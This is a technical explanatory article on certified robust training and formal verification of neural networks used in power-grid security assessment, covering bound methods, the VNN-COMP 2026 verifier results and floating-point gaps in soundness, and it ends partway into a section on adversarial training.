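# Certified robust training for neural networks in power grids, and its limits

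## Neural networks in power grids and the idea of a robustness certificate

Certified robust training prepares a neural network so that one can later prove that no small change to its inputs will cause a specified kind of error. Researchers developed most of the methods on image classifiers. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, presented what they believed to be the first framework for proving how a neural network behaves in a power system application. They wrote mainly about verification, which checks a network after training. Certified training includes that check in the training process, so that the proof is more likely to succeed on the finished network.

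Grid operators have reason to want such proofs, because a wrong answer from a grid program can contribute to a blackout, and engineers can learn much less by inspecting a neural network than by inspecting the equations it replaces. But a proof covers only the network, inputs and property it specifies, and a real grid sometimes operates under conditions the proof doesn't cover.

### What a grid operator computes

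A transmission grid is a set of buses joined by lines and transformers. A bus is a node where generators, loads and lines meet, usually a set of conductors in a substation. Every line has a rating, the most power it may carry without overheating or sagging too close to the ground. The topology is the list of lines, transformers and switches in service at a given moment. It changes whenever a crew takes a line out for maintenance or a fault trips one.

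In an ordinary grid nobody sets the flow on a line directly. Generators inject power, customers withdraw it, and the flow divides itself among all the parallel paths. Working out the flows from the injections is the power flow problem. In its full form, AC power flow, the equations tie the voltage magnitude and phase angle at every bus to active power (which does the work) and reactive power (which sustains the voltages). They are nonlinear, so a solver has to iterate. DC power flow is an approximation which, despite its name, still describes an alternating-current grid. It fixes every voltage magnitude at its nominal value, ignores losses and assumes small differences in angle. What remains is linear:

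flow from bus i to bus j = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / Xᵢⱼ

where θ is the phase angle at a bus and X the reactance of the line. This is much quicker to solve, but it leaves voltage problems out altogether.

The operator first needs to know the present condition of the grid. State estimation does this by computing the most likely voltages and flows from redundant, noisy measurements. Security assessment then tests whether the grid could withstand a disturbance. The usual standard is N-1 security, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. A grid with a thousand lines therefore needs about a thousand power flow calculations for one operating point, and more if the operator also wants to know whether oscillations die out after a disturbance. Optimal power flow (OPF) is the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within grid limits. Its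 security-constrained version adds the N-1 limits.

All this takes time, and the operator has little of it. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs a grid with about 1,250 generating units. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review of its own options, ERCOT says its security-constrained OPF is so slow that it has to limit the scope of its real-time studies.

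### Why operators want neural networks, and where they have them

Engineers can train a neural network on many cases solved with slower conventional methods, then get each new answer from a few matrix multiplications. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis timed this on the IEEE 14-bus system, a small standard test grid. Checking one operating point for all the outages considered took 0.22 seconds on average with AC power flow and a stability model. The network took 0.00007 seconds, which is about 3,000 times faster.

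An article in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2022) describes how an operator might use that speed. The network sorts a very large number of scenarios, conventional tools examine the few critical ones in detail, and the operator makes the final decision. The network's mistakes can still do harm in this modest role. If it labels an unsafe scenario "safe", the scenario drops out of the screening and nobody looks at it again, whereas labeling a safe scenario "unsafe" only wastes some computing time.

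Grid operators already use machine learning daily for forecasting. ERCOT predicts the charge of its batteries and the demand of large flexible loads up to a week ahead, mostly with decision-tree and regression methods, and adds a neural network for some extreme weather. The research organisation RAND reports that operators in the United States and elsewhere also use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that AI is also used to plan maintenance, and that inconsistent or unauditable outputs limit wider use.

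Learned replacements for power flow calculations are mostly still in trials. The Los Angeles Times' *ThinkLabs AI Teams with Southern California Edison to Explore AI-Powered Solutions* (2026) describes a utility's trial in which, according to the vendor, a model processed a year of hourly power flows on more than 100 circuits in under three minutes. At Brookhaven National Laboratory, GridSearch screens thousands of possible connection points for large new loads such as data centres. The laboratory's chief AI scientist, Hendrik Hamann, claims speed-ups of up to 1,000 times in R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS*. MeriTalk (2026) reported that an official at Argonne National Laboratory told a conference that a new grid model had computed 4,000 times faster in demonstration projects than most utilities can. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds AI tools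 for connection studies and real-time support of operators, according to Larson (2026) in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for connection planning.

Optimisation looks further off, at least in Texas. ERCOT's review lists a faster security-constrained OPF only as a potential use.

These organisations mostly advertise speed. Hamann also called GridSearch's evaluations accurate and robust. Accuracy does not guarantee robustness, because a network can be accurate on nearly every case its makers try and still fail on a case only slightly different from one of them.

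### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a slight change, deliberate or accidental, that makes a network give a wrong output. In a power grid, accidental changes may matter as much as attacks. ERCOT traced most pricing anomalies in its real-time market to errors in the input data for its dispatch program, and said some could go unnoticed for more than six months.

In the 14-bus study, the network took the outputs of four generators as input, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and labelled the operating point "safe" or "unsafe". It was right on 99.8% of the test points, but only 15 of the 1,500 points were safe, so a network that always returned "unsafe" would have scored 99.0%. This one got 3 of the 15 wrong. One of the safe points was (1.0, 1.0, 0.4444, 0.7778). Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis found that lowering each of the four numbers by about 0.005 changed the label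 to "unsafe", although the grid was still safe by conventional calculation. This mistake would only have raised a false alarm, but on a 9-bus grid, one of their networks labelled 11 of 1,174 unsafe test points as safe.

A changed input that flips the network's label is an adversarial example only if the new label is wrong. If the input changed because generation changed, the grid may have crossed from safe to unsafe, in which case the label should flip. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis therefore re-ran the conventional assessment on each flip before counting it as an error. If the input changed because of a measurement error and the grid stayed the same, the original label is still correct. The same change in input can therefore make a flip correct in one case and an error in the other, and the network cannot distinguish the two cases.

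Testing alone cannot rule out errors. In *Closing the Loop*, Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022) calculate that an exhaustive test with ten inputs and only ten steps along each already needs ten billion evaluations, and it still leaves the space between the steps untested. Random sampling needs fewer evaluations, but it can only support a claim that errors are rare, not that there are none. Even that claim holds only for conditions like those in the test set, and RAND's researchers worry about disasters and emergencies, which training data represent poorly. Inputs from an attacker, or from a sensor stuck at a wrong value, are not drawn at random either.

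### The four parts of a certificate

A certificate is a proof that a network's output keeps a stated property for every input in a perturbation set. It has four parts, and the claim is nearly meaningless if any of them is vague.

- The network, f, with all its weights fixed. Retraining it, even briefly, voids the certificate.
- The perturbation set, the collection of changed inputs that the proof covers. Most often it contains every input within a radius ε of a measured input x. In the ℓ∞ norm, the usual choice, ε is the largest change allowed to any single input, and all the inputs may change at once.
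- The output property, P. For a classifier it might be that the label stays "secure"; for a network that sets generators, that no setting exceeds its limit.
- The verifier, the program that tries to produce the proof.

Put together, the claim reads:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, the property P(f(x′)) holds.

Many classifiers compute a score s and label an input "secure" if s is positive. The claim that every input in the perturbation set is classified as secure is then true exactly when the lowest score in the set is above zero, so a question about infinitely many inputs becomes a search for one minimum. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used an optimisation program to find that minimum exactly. Methods that need less computation calculate a lower bound on it instead, and if the bound is positive, the minimum must be too.

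A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it can decide every case, given enough time. Soundness is essential, because an unsound verifier does not produce proofs. When a sound but incomplete verifier reaches no answer, this means only that the method was too coarse to rule out an adversarial example, not that one exists. Completeness is useful but not essential, and it takes a lot of computation. On a 162-bus grid, the exact method of Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis had not finished after 50 minutes for an ordinary network with four layers of 100 neurons. When they trained a version with 80% of the weights set to zero, the method finished the same check in 22 seconds.

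The formula refers only to the network's output, so a valid proof does not show that the output is correct. In the 9-bus study, the verifier proved that one network returned "safe" for every input in a box around the point of lowest generation and load. The truly safe region ended at 31.7% of each input's range, and the box reached slightly past that. The network was therefore wrong on some points inside the box, even though the proof was valid.

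Certificates also differ in the range of inputs they cover. A local guarantee covers the neighbourhood of one measured input, so each new measurement needs its own. A global guarantee covers a whole operating range, such as every combination of loads between half and full demand. A global guarantee that a security classifier's label never changes makes no sense, because the label has to change somewhere in the range. Global guarantees suit numerical outputs better. For example, a limit on how far a generator setting can exceed its maximum is useful over the entire range.

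Most certificates are deterministic and hold for every input in the set. Randomised smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of an input, gives a probabilistic certificate. A failure rate of 0.1% means that the procedure, which relies on random draws, has at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a certificate that does not hold. A certificate that does hold still covers every input in the set.

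Researchers compare whole networks by their clean accuracy and certified accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share classified correctly and also proved stable within the chosen radius ε. The two are equal at ε = 0, and certified accuracy cannot rise as ε grows. In the 162-bus study, the sparse network classified 2,983 of 3,000 test points correctly, a clean accuracy of 99.4%. For changes of up to 1% of each input's range, more than 99% of the points were correct and provably stable, a share that Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis call adversarial accuracy. This share dropped at larger radii, partly because the larger changes moved the grid across its real security boundary, where the classification should change.

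High certified accuracy at a large radius therefore does not always mean that a network is useful. A network that classified every input as "unsafe" would be stable at every radius. On the 14-bus test points, it would have 99.0% clean accuracy and 99.0% certified accuracy, but it would be useless because it could not tell safe points from unsafe ones.

### A toy grid and a toy network

In a small example, buses 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle of three equal lines, each rated 1.0 (one unit might stand for 100 MW). A generator at bus 1 supplies loads of 1.0 at bus 2 and 0.4 at bus 3.

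Under DC power flow, power for a neighbouring bus splits two to one between the direct line and the detour through the third bus, because the detour is twice as long. Of the 1.0 for bus 2, 0.667 goes directly and 0.333 goes through bus 3. Of the 0.4 for bus 3, 0.267 goes directly and 0.133 goes through bus 2. Line 1-2 therefore carries 0.8 in total, and line 1-3 carries 0.6. The two detours run in opposite directions on line 2-3, leaving a net flow of 0.2 from bus 3 to bus 2. All three flows are below the rating.

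The toy network reads two numbers, x₁, the flow on line 1-2, and x₂, the flow on line 1-3. It computes

s = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

where ReLU, the standard building block of such networks, leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one by zero. The network returns "secure" when s is above 0 and "insecure" otherwise. Both terms have a physical reading. The sum x₁ + x₂ is the total load, so the first ReLU measures load in excess of 1.0. The difference x₁ − x₂ is the flow from bus 3 to bus 2, because the three lines are equal. With x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.6,

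s = 1 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.4

and the label is "secure".

Now suppose that each reading may be off by up to ε = 0.1. The perturbation set is a square, with x₁ between 0.7 and 0.9 and x₂ between 0.5 and 0.7. Neither ReLU has a negative input anywhere in the square, so the formula simplifies to s = 2 − 2x₁. The lowest score is 0.2, at x₁ = 0.9. This is above zero, so the label "secure" holds for every pair of readings in the square. This is a complete certificate that is local and deterministic, and its verifier is a few lines of algebra. It could succeed at any radius below 0.2, but at 0.2 the square includes x₁ = 1.0, where the score is zero.

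The toy example also shows how testing can miss a failure. At ε = 0.21, x₁ runs from 0.59 to 1.01, and every point with x₁ at 1.0 or above has the label "insecure". Those points form a strip along one edge that covers about 2.4% of the square. Twenty random test points would all miss the strip about 62% of the time. With only two inputs, one could still see the strip by drawing the square.

The network is an illustration, not a real security rule. This grid fails the N-1 standard because, if line 1-2 trips, line 1-3 has to carry the whole load of 1.4, which exceeds its rating of 1.0. The network still returns "secure", and the certificate for that label at ε = 0.1 is valid.

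## Computing bounds on a network's worst-case output

At ε = 0.1, a few lines of algebra were enough to certify the toy network, because neither ReLU had a negative input anywhere in the square and the network reduced to one linear formula. At ε = 0.15, the square runs from 0.65 to 0.95 in x₁ and from 0.45 to 0.75 in x₂. Wherever x₂ exceeds x₁, the second ReLU has a negative input and returns zero, so one linear formula no longer covers the whole square. With two ReLUs, one can still work through the cases by hand, but a network with hundreds of them needs a procedure that a computer can follow.

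If z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ stand for the inputs of the two ReLUs, the score is

s = 1 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)

and a verifier has to show that s stays above zero on the whole square. The true minimum is 0.1. The methods below differ in how close they get to it and in how much computing they need.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer, from the limits on the inputs. For a linear layer z = Wx + b, it is convenient to describe each interval by its centre c and its radius r:

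centre of z = Wc + b

radius of z = |W|r

Here |W| is the weight matrix with all minus signs removed. The radii always add, since each input can move in whichever direction pushes the output further. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it separately to the lower and upper limits gives the limits of its output.

On the toy network the calculation goes as follows.

- z₁ has centre 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4 and radius 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3, so it lies between 0.1 and 0.7.
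- z₂ has centre 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and the same radius, so it lies between −0.1 and 0.5.
- After the ReLUs, the intervals run from 0.1 to 0.7 and from 0 to 0.5.
- The score is lowest if both sit at their upper limits: 1 − 0.7 − 0.5 = −0.2.

The score never falls below −0.2, but a negative bound doesn't prove anything about the label. The bound is loose because z₁ and z₂ both depend on x₂. For z₁ to reach 0.7, x₂ must be 0.75, and for z₂ to reach 0.5, x₂ must be 0.45, so no single pair of readings does both. IBP adds the two worst cases anyway, because after the first layer it keeps only the ranges and not which inputs produced them. Numerical analysts call this the dependency problem. It recurs at every layer of a deep network, and the intervals can become very wide.

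IBP's advantage is that it needs only about two matrix multiplications per layer, compared with one for the network itself, which is little enough computation to repeat at every training step. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the best results in certified training currently come from methods that include these loose bounds in the training loss.

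### Linear relaxation

CROWN, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, avoids much of this loss by keeping the bound as a formula in x₁ and x₂ and putting in numbers only at the end. Linear layers cause no difficulty, because substituting one linear formula into another gives a third. The ReLUs do, and how CROWN treats each of them depends on the range l to u of its input. If l is zero or more, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged and CROWN replaces it by z. If u is zero or less, it replaces it by 0. If the range includes both signs, the ReLU is undecided, and CROWN encloses it between two straight lines. The upper one joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph:

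ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

The lower one is αz, where the slope α may be anything from 0 to 1.

In the toy network, z₁ never falls below 0.1, so ReLU(z₁) is just z₁. The other ReLU is undecided, with l = −0.1 and u = 0.5, and its upper line is (5/6)(z₂ + 0.1). It enters s with a minus sign, so a lower bound on s needs the upper line:

s ≥ 1 − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) − (5/6)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) = 1.917 − 1.833x₁ − 0.167x₂

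The bound now decreases as either input increases, so its minimum is 0.05, at the corner x₁ = 0.95, x₂ = 0.75. Since this is above zero, the label "secure" is certified. An increase in x₂ lowers the score through z₁ and raises it through z₂. The bound improved because these two effects nearly cancel in the coefficient of x₂.

CROWN's lower bound is still 0.05 below the true minimum. In the worst corner, z₂ is 0.2, so the real ReLU returns 0.2, but CROWN's straight line gives 0.25. Each undecided ReLU adds a similar error, which grows with the range of its input, so tightening these ranges is worth a lot of computation.

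For the same network and this grid condition, IBP can certify only radii below ε = 0.1 (at exactly 0.1 its bound is zero), CROWN can certify radii below about 0.167, and an exact method can certify radii below 0.2. A small certified radius may therefore mean that the network is fragile, or only that the verifier is coarse.

### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound resolves an undecided ReLU by treating its two cases separately. In the toy network, it splits the square into the part where z₂ ≥ 0 and the part where z₂ ≤ 0.

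In the first part, the ReLU passes z₂ through and the score is 2 − 2x₁, which has a minimum of 0.1 at x₁ = 0.95. In the other part, the ReLU returns zero and the score is 2 − x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.3 over the whole square. The lower of the two bounds is 0.1, and readings such as (0.95, 0.6) attain it, so it is the exact minimum.

Using the constraint x₁ ≤ x₂, which holds in that part, can raise the bound above 0.3. Adding β(x₁ − x₂) to the score, with β ≥ 0, cannot raise the score there, so the minimum of the new expression is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1 the expression becomes 2 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.5. The tighter bound makes no difference here, but in a large network it often determines whether a case needs another split.

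A verifier that only has to certify a label can stop once every case has a bound above zero. If a case doesn't, the verifier splits it again on another ReLU. Some verifiers split the input ranges instead, which works well for networks with few inputs.

The older route to an exact answer is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Every undecided ReLU, with input z and output y, gets a switch d that is either 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

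y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ ud,  y ≤ z − l(1 − d)

With d = 1 these constraints force y = z, and with d = 0 they force y = 0. A general-purpose solver then minimises the score over the inputs and the switches together. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis found their exact minima for grid networks this way. The solver usually begins by letting d take fractional values. On the toy network this gives the same upper line as CROWN and the same bound of 0.05, and the solver reaches 0.1 only after trying d = 0 and d = 1. So a mixed-integer solver also does branch and bound, solving a linear optimisation problem at every step.

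### Why exact answers can take so long

Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases. The 162-bus network whose exact check did not finish had 400 hidden neurons, so there could in principle be more than 10¹²⁰ cases.

Clever programming can reduce this number but probably cannot remove the problem, because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. A method that solved every case quickly would also give a fast way to solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found one. Kaulen and colleagues credit the proof to Katz and colleagues (2017) and to Sälzer and Lange (2021). The idea is to encode a logical formula as a network. The formula is made of clauses such as "a or b or c", where each variable is 1 if true and 0 if false. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. One layer of ReLUs can therefore check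 all the clauses at once, and a few more neurons can exclude inputs between 0 and 1. Some input then brings the output up to a given level exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is a classic NP-hard problem.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned 100 random formulas, each with up to 100 variables, into verification problems for the competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Four verifiers answered all 100. How long a particular network takes to verify depends mostly on how many of its neurons stay undecided. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen demonstrated this with a program that increases the number of undecided neurons in a network without changing the function it computes, which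 makes the network harder to verify. Having fewer undecided neurons makes verification faster. The sparse version of the 162-bus network was much quicker to check than the original, and training can aim for the same effect directly.

### α,β-CROWN

The most successful verifier of recent years, α,β-CROWN, combines nearly all the methods described so far. It first computes CROWN bounds on a graphics processor for many cases at once. It then adjusts the slopes α of the lower lines by gradient ascent to raise the final bound as far as it can. This would not help on the toy network, where both ReLUs enter the score with a minus sign and only the upper line counts. If the bound is still negative, the program splits on undecided neurons and uses the multipliers β to include each case's sign conditions in the bound. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that exclude impossible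 combinations of neuron states. For smaller networks, it can use a mixed-integer solver after tightening the ranges l and u with its own bounds.

Both its relaxation and its splitting work for sigmoid, sine and other curved functions as well as ReLUs. This matters for power grids because the AC power flow equations contain sines and cosines.

Other verifiers enclose each layer's outputs in zonotopes or star sets, which are shapes that fit better than boxes. NeuralSAT uses a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of neuron states turns out to be impossible, it records a rule that excludes that combination from the rest of the search.

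### What verifiers could solve in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2026 the organisers ran thirteen tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Each instance consisted of a network, a set of inputs with a property to prove, and a time limit, often around two minutes. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, got nothing for running out of time, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100. The regular track had 3,373 instances across 24 benchmarks, so a tool that was best on every benchmark would have scored 2,400.

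| Tool (rank) | Main method | Score | Instances decided | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (1) | linear relaxation, branch and bound | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck (2) | linear relaxation, zonotopes, branch and bound | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT (3) | zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT (4) | rule learning with bounds | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV (5) | star sets | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
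| SuperSimple (9) | linear relaxation without splitting | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN decided 94% of the instances, 1,982 of them by a proof and 1,182 by a counterexample. It also won the smaller extended track, and it had already won in 2025 against six other tools, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Its lead in 2026 deserves a small discount, because its own team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks. Tool developers may also tune their settings for each benchmark, so an engineer who downloads the program and runs it on a new network should expect somewhat less.

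The bottom row of the table gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. It shows the results for SuperSimple, a baseline written by Konstantin Kaulen that looks for counterexamples, computes CROWN bounds with and without optimised slopes, and then stops without splitting. It produced 544 proofs. The comparison slightly understates what SuperSimple can prove, because the designers of several image benchmarks had already removed the instances that plain CROWN could prove.

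Which networks are within reach depends surprisingly little on their size. The next table shows the best result in some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Decided by the highest-scoring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
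| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 of 200 (next best: 123) |

The collision-avoidance networks are a good measure of progress. When Katz and colleagues first published them, verification took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. α,β-CROWN also handled VGG16, the largest network in the competition, without difficulty, but there were only 18 instances, some of which allowed just one pixel to change.

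Most tools failed on small transformers, because the attention mechanism multiplies neuron outputs together and passes them through exponentials, and both operations are hard to bound tightly. On the traffic-sign networks, whose weights and activations are mostly restricted to +1 and −1, all 36 answers were counterexamples rather than proofs.

Verification can also time out on networks from certified training. For one benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six such image classifiers, using 10,000 test images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It left 2,994 of the 60,000 instances undecided, about 5%, but the share was 14% for one network. He then picked 60 of the 60,000 instances, deliberately favouring slow ones, and α,β-CROWN decided 38 of them in the competition.

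Most networks proposed for grid operation have at most a few hundred inputs and far fewer neurons than an image classifier, so they are at the easier end of this range. α,β-CROWN also decided 68 of 69 questions about networks that predict optimal power flow solutions, a benchmark that a later section discusses.

### Wrong answers

The column of wrong answers counts both false proofs and invalid or missing counterexamples, though false proofs are more serious. Agate, which came last, had 955 wrong answers. Its author, David Shriver, attributes them to a late bug in the part of the program that writes out counterexamples. Such a mistake is harmless because anyone can run the network on the supposed counterexample and see that it fails.

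A false proof is much harder to spot. Under the rules, a tool loses points for one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so the table gives a lower limit on the number of false proofs. On the transformer benchmark, for example, ACT reported proofs of all 200 instances, while the next-best tool, α,β-CROWN, reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed instances with easily found counterexamples, so hardly any of those left could expose a false proof. ACT had 10 wrong answers on other benchmarks. At most 77 of its proofs were produced by no other tool, and although these may be correct, an operator should not treat them as established.

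To catch such errors, the α,β-CROWN team built another benchmark, SoundnessBench, which contains counterexamples that the usual searches tend to miss. α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer in the regular track came on this benchmark. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers in that track, although Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak produced it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A clean record in a competition is reassuring, but a bug in the verifier could still make a proof wrong. For the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to write out their proofs so that a separate, much simpler program can check them.

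### Rounding in the network that runs

Even a verifier without bugs proves a property of a mathematical function that differs slightly from the one the control-room computer runs. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round the result of every operation. Machine-learning libraries usually use a 32-bit format, which holds about seven decimal digits.

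Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 from left to right, because the format cannot hold 16,777,217 and rounds it down to 16,777,216. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1, and 64-bit arithmetic gives 1 in either order. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary with the chip, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch. The same weights can therefore give slightly different scores on two machines, and sometimes on the same machine at different times.

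Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that ordinary rounding alone can make a network violate a property that a verifier has proved. They trained two small image classifiers and checked them with MIPVerify, a mixed-integer verifier. They dimmed each test image until MIPVerify could only just prove its label stable, then searched the perturbation set for an image that the running network misclassified. They tested 64 images with five ways of running the network and found a contradiction in 82 of the 320 cases. A fast convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of these, and plain matrix multiplication on the same graphics processor accounted for 8.

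That rate is for images chosen to lie at the very edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so it is a poor guide to how often a typical certificate fails. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original images in one of the two sets and none of the dimmed versions, because the looseness of its bounds acted as a safety margin. To get a false certificate from CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to build a special network whose decision depended on a difference of about one ten-millionth. Rounding error cannot invalidate the toy network's certificate at ε = 0.15. Computing its score takes a handful of operations on numbers near 1, with a total rounding error below one millionth, and even CROWN's bound of 0.05 is more than 50,000 times larger.

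VNN-COMP had the same problem with counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample if it met the specification within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted a slightly relaxed version of it, and both would count as right. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly inside the stated set, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of a standard program. If this output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the standard program also rounds.

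### Networks built to deceive a verifier

Ordinary rounding errors are tiny and matter only near a boundary, but a network designed to exploit rounding can behave completely differently from the one the verifier analysed.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier can be sound for the ideal network, which computes with exact real numbers, without being sound for the deployed network, whose possible outputs may fall outside the verifier's bounds. If the hardware may add numbers in any order, then for some sums, interval bounds computed in one order miss a value that another order produces. The same holds for the zonotope method they analysed, and CROWN-type bounds reduce to intervals for such sums. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because it would still analyse the ideal network.

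They then hid switches in a classifier of handwritten digits. Each switch either had no effect or made the classifier give wrong labels, depending on the arithmetic precision or the order in which numbers were added. In one case, the same network on the same graphics processor classified 0.11% of the test images correctly when given them one at a time, and 98.11% when given them in groups of ten.

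Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on these networks, including MIPVerify, DeepPoly and two members of the CROWN family. All eight detected the easiest of the order-dependent switches, and four detected a harder one. None detected the hardest, or the switch that depended on precision. The precision switch activated every time, but the hardest order-dependent switch never activated in the eight computing environments they tried, so there the verifiers missed a possible failure rather than an observed one.

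A grid operator that trains its own network on its own data therefore mainly has to deal with ordinary rounding errors. If it instead buys a finished network and relies on a certificate to decide whether to trust that network, the supplier has an opportunity to hide something in it.

### Closing the gap

The simplest remedy is to add a safety margin, either by proving the property for a slightly larger radius or by requiring the score to stay above some small positive number. Jia and Rinard warn that a margin alone guarantees nothing, because a network can magnify its own rounding errors by any factor. The proof also needs a bound on the rounding error of the particular network running on the particular software, and the margin must exceed that bound. The bound takes a minute to calculate for the toy network, but for a deep network on a graphics processor, the bound may be too pessimistic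 to be useful.

Fixed-point arithmetic stores every number as a whole multiple of a small unit, for example 0.8 as 800 thousandths. Sums are then the same in any order, as long as they do not overflow. Rounding errors still occur, but they have a known limit, which a verifier can include. The network becomes coarser, however, and in 2020 Jia and Rinard noted that few people had studied how to train such networks to be robust.

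The other way is to fix the processor, the software version and the order of operations. Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds cover the deployed network if the verifier uses exactly the same order, precision and rounding. That information can be awkward to get. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that the standard file formats for networks do not record it, and describes work that verifies the network's C code instead. Some software libraries give identical results on every run, though according to *TAO* (2025) they noticeably reduce speed and increase engineering effort.

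Small grid networks would probably still be fast enough with a fixed order of operations. If it made the 14-bus network a hundred times slower, the network would still be about 30 times faster than the conventional calculation it replaces.

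## Training a network on its worst-case bounds

If training produces weights that leave hundreds of neurons undecided, a verifier may run out of time even when no adversarial example exists near the input. Certified training tries to prevent this by adjusting the weights to lower a computed upper bound on the worst-case loss.

### The worst case as a training objective

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. For a classifier with a single score s, a common choice for an example labelled "secure" is the logistic loss:

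loss(s) = log(1 + e^(−s))

The loss is large when the score is far below zero and shrinks towards zero as the score grows. The toy network has a score of s = 0.4 at the measured point (0.8, 0.6), so its loss there is 0.513. Classifiers with many classes apply a similar formula to the gaps between the correct class's score and each of the other scores.

Robust training judges each example by its worst point in the perturbation set. Madry and colleagues wrote this down in 2018 as a min-max problem:

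choose the weights that minimise the average, over all training examples (x, y), of
max loss(f(x′), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The logistic loss falls as the score rises, so the inner maximum occurs where the score is lowest. For the toy network at ε = 0.15, the lowest score is 0.1, which gives a worst-case loss of 0.644.

An exact verifier could compute the worst-case loss, but training needs it for every example and again each time the weights change. Solving an NP-hard problem each time is infeasible with tens of thousands of images, so practical methods estimate the worst-case loss instead. Adversarial training estimates it from below by searching for bad inputs, and certified training estimates it from above with a bound.

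### Adversarial training

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how the loss changes with each input, moves the inputs a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and projects them back onto the perturbation set whenever they leave it. After several steps, training uses the resulting point, x_adv, in place of the original example.

Near the toy network's measured point, the score is 2 − 2x₁, so raising x₁ raises the loss and x₂ has no effect. PGD therefore moves to (0.95, 0.6), where the score is 0.1. This is the true worst case, which is easy to find in a network with only two inputs and two ReLUs. In a large network, PGD can stop at a local maximum where the loss is lower than in the true worst case.

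Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a long cycle in which each new defence worked against the attacks known at the time but failed against the next kind. PGD training has lasted better than most defences. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, used it to train a seven-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A strong set of attacks, which could change each pixel value by up to 2/255 (about 0.8% of the full range), failed on 72.4% of the test images.

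However, a failed attack does not prove that the network is stable. Mao and colleagues gave a verifier 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten images, and it certified none of them, so they list the certified accuracy as about zero. Ten images are a small sample, and the network may well be stable on most of the 72.4%, but an operator who needs proof still cannot get it.

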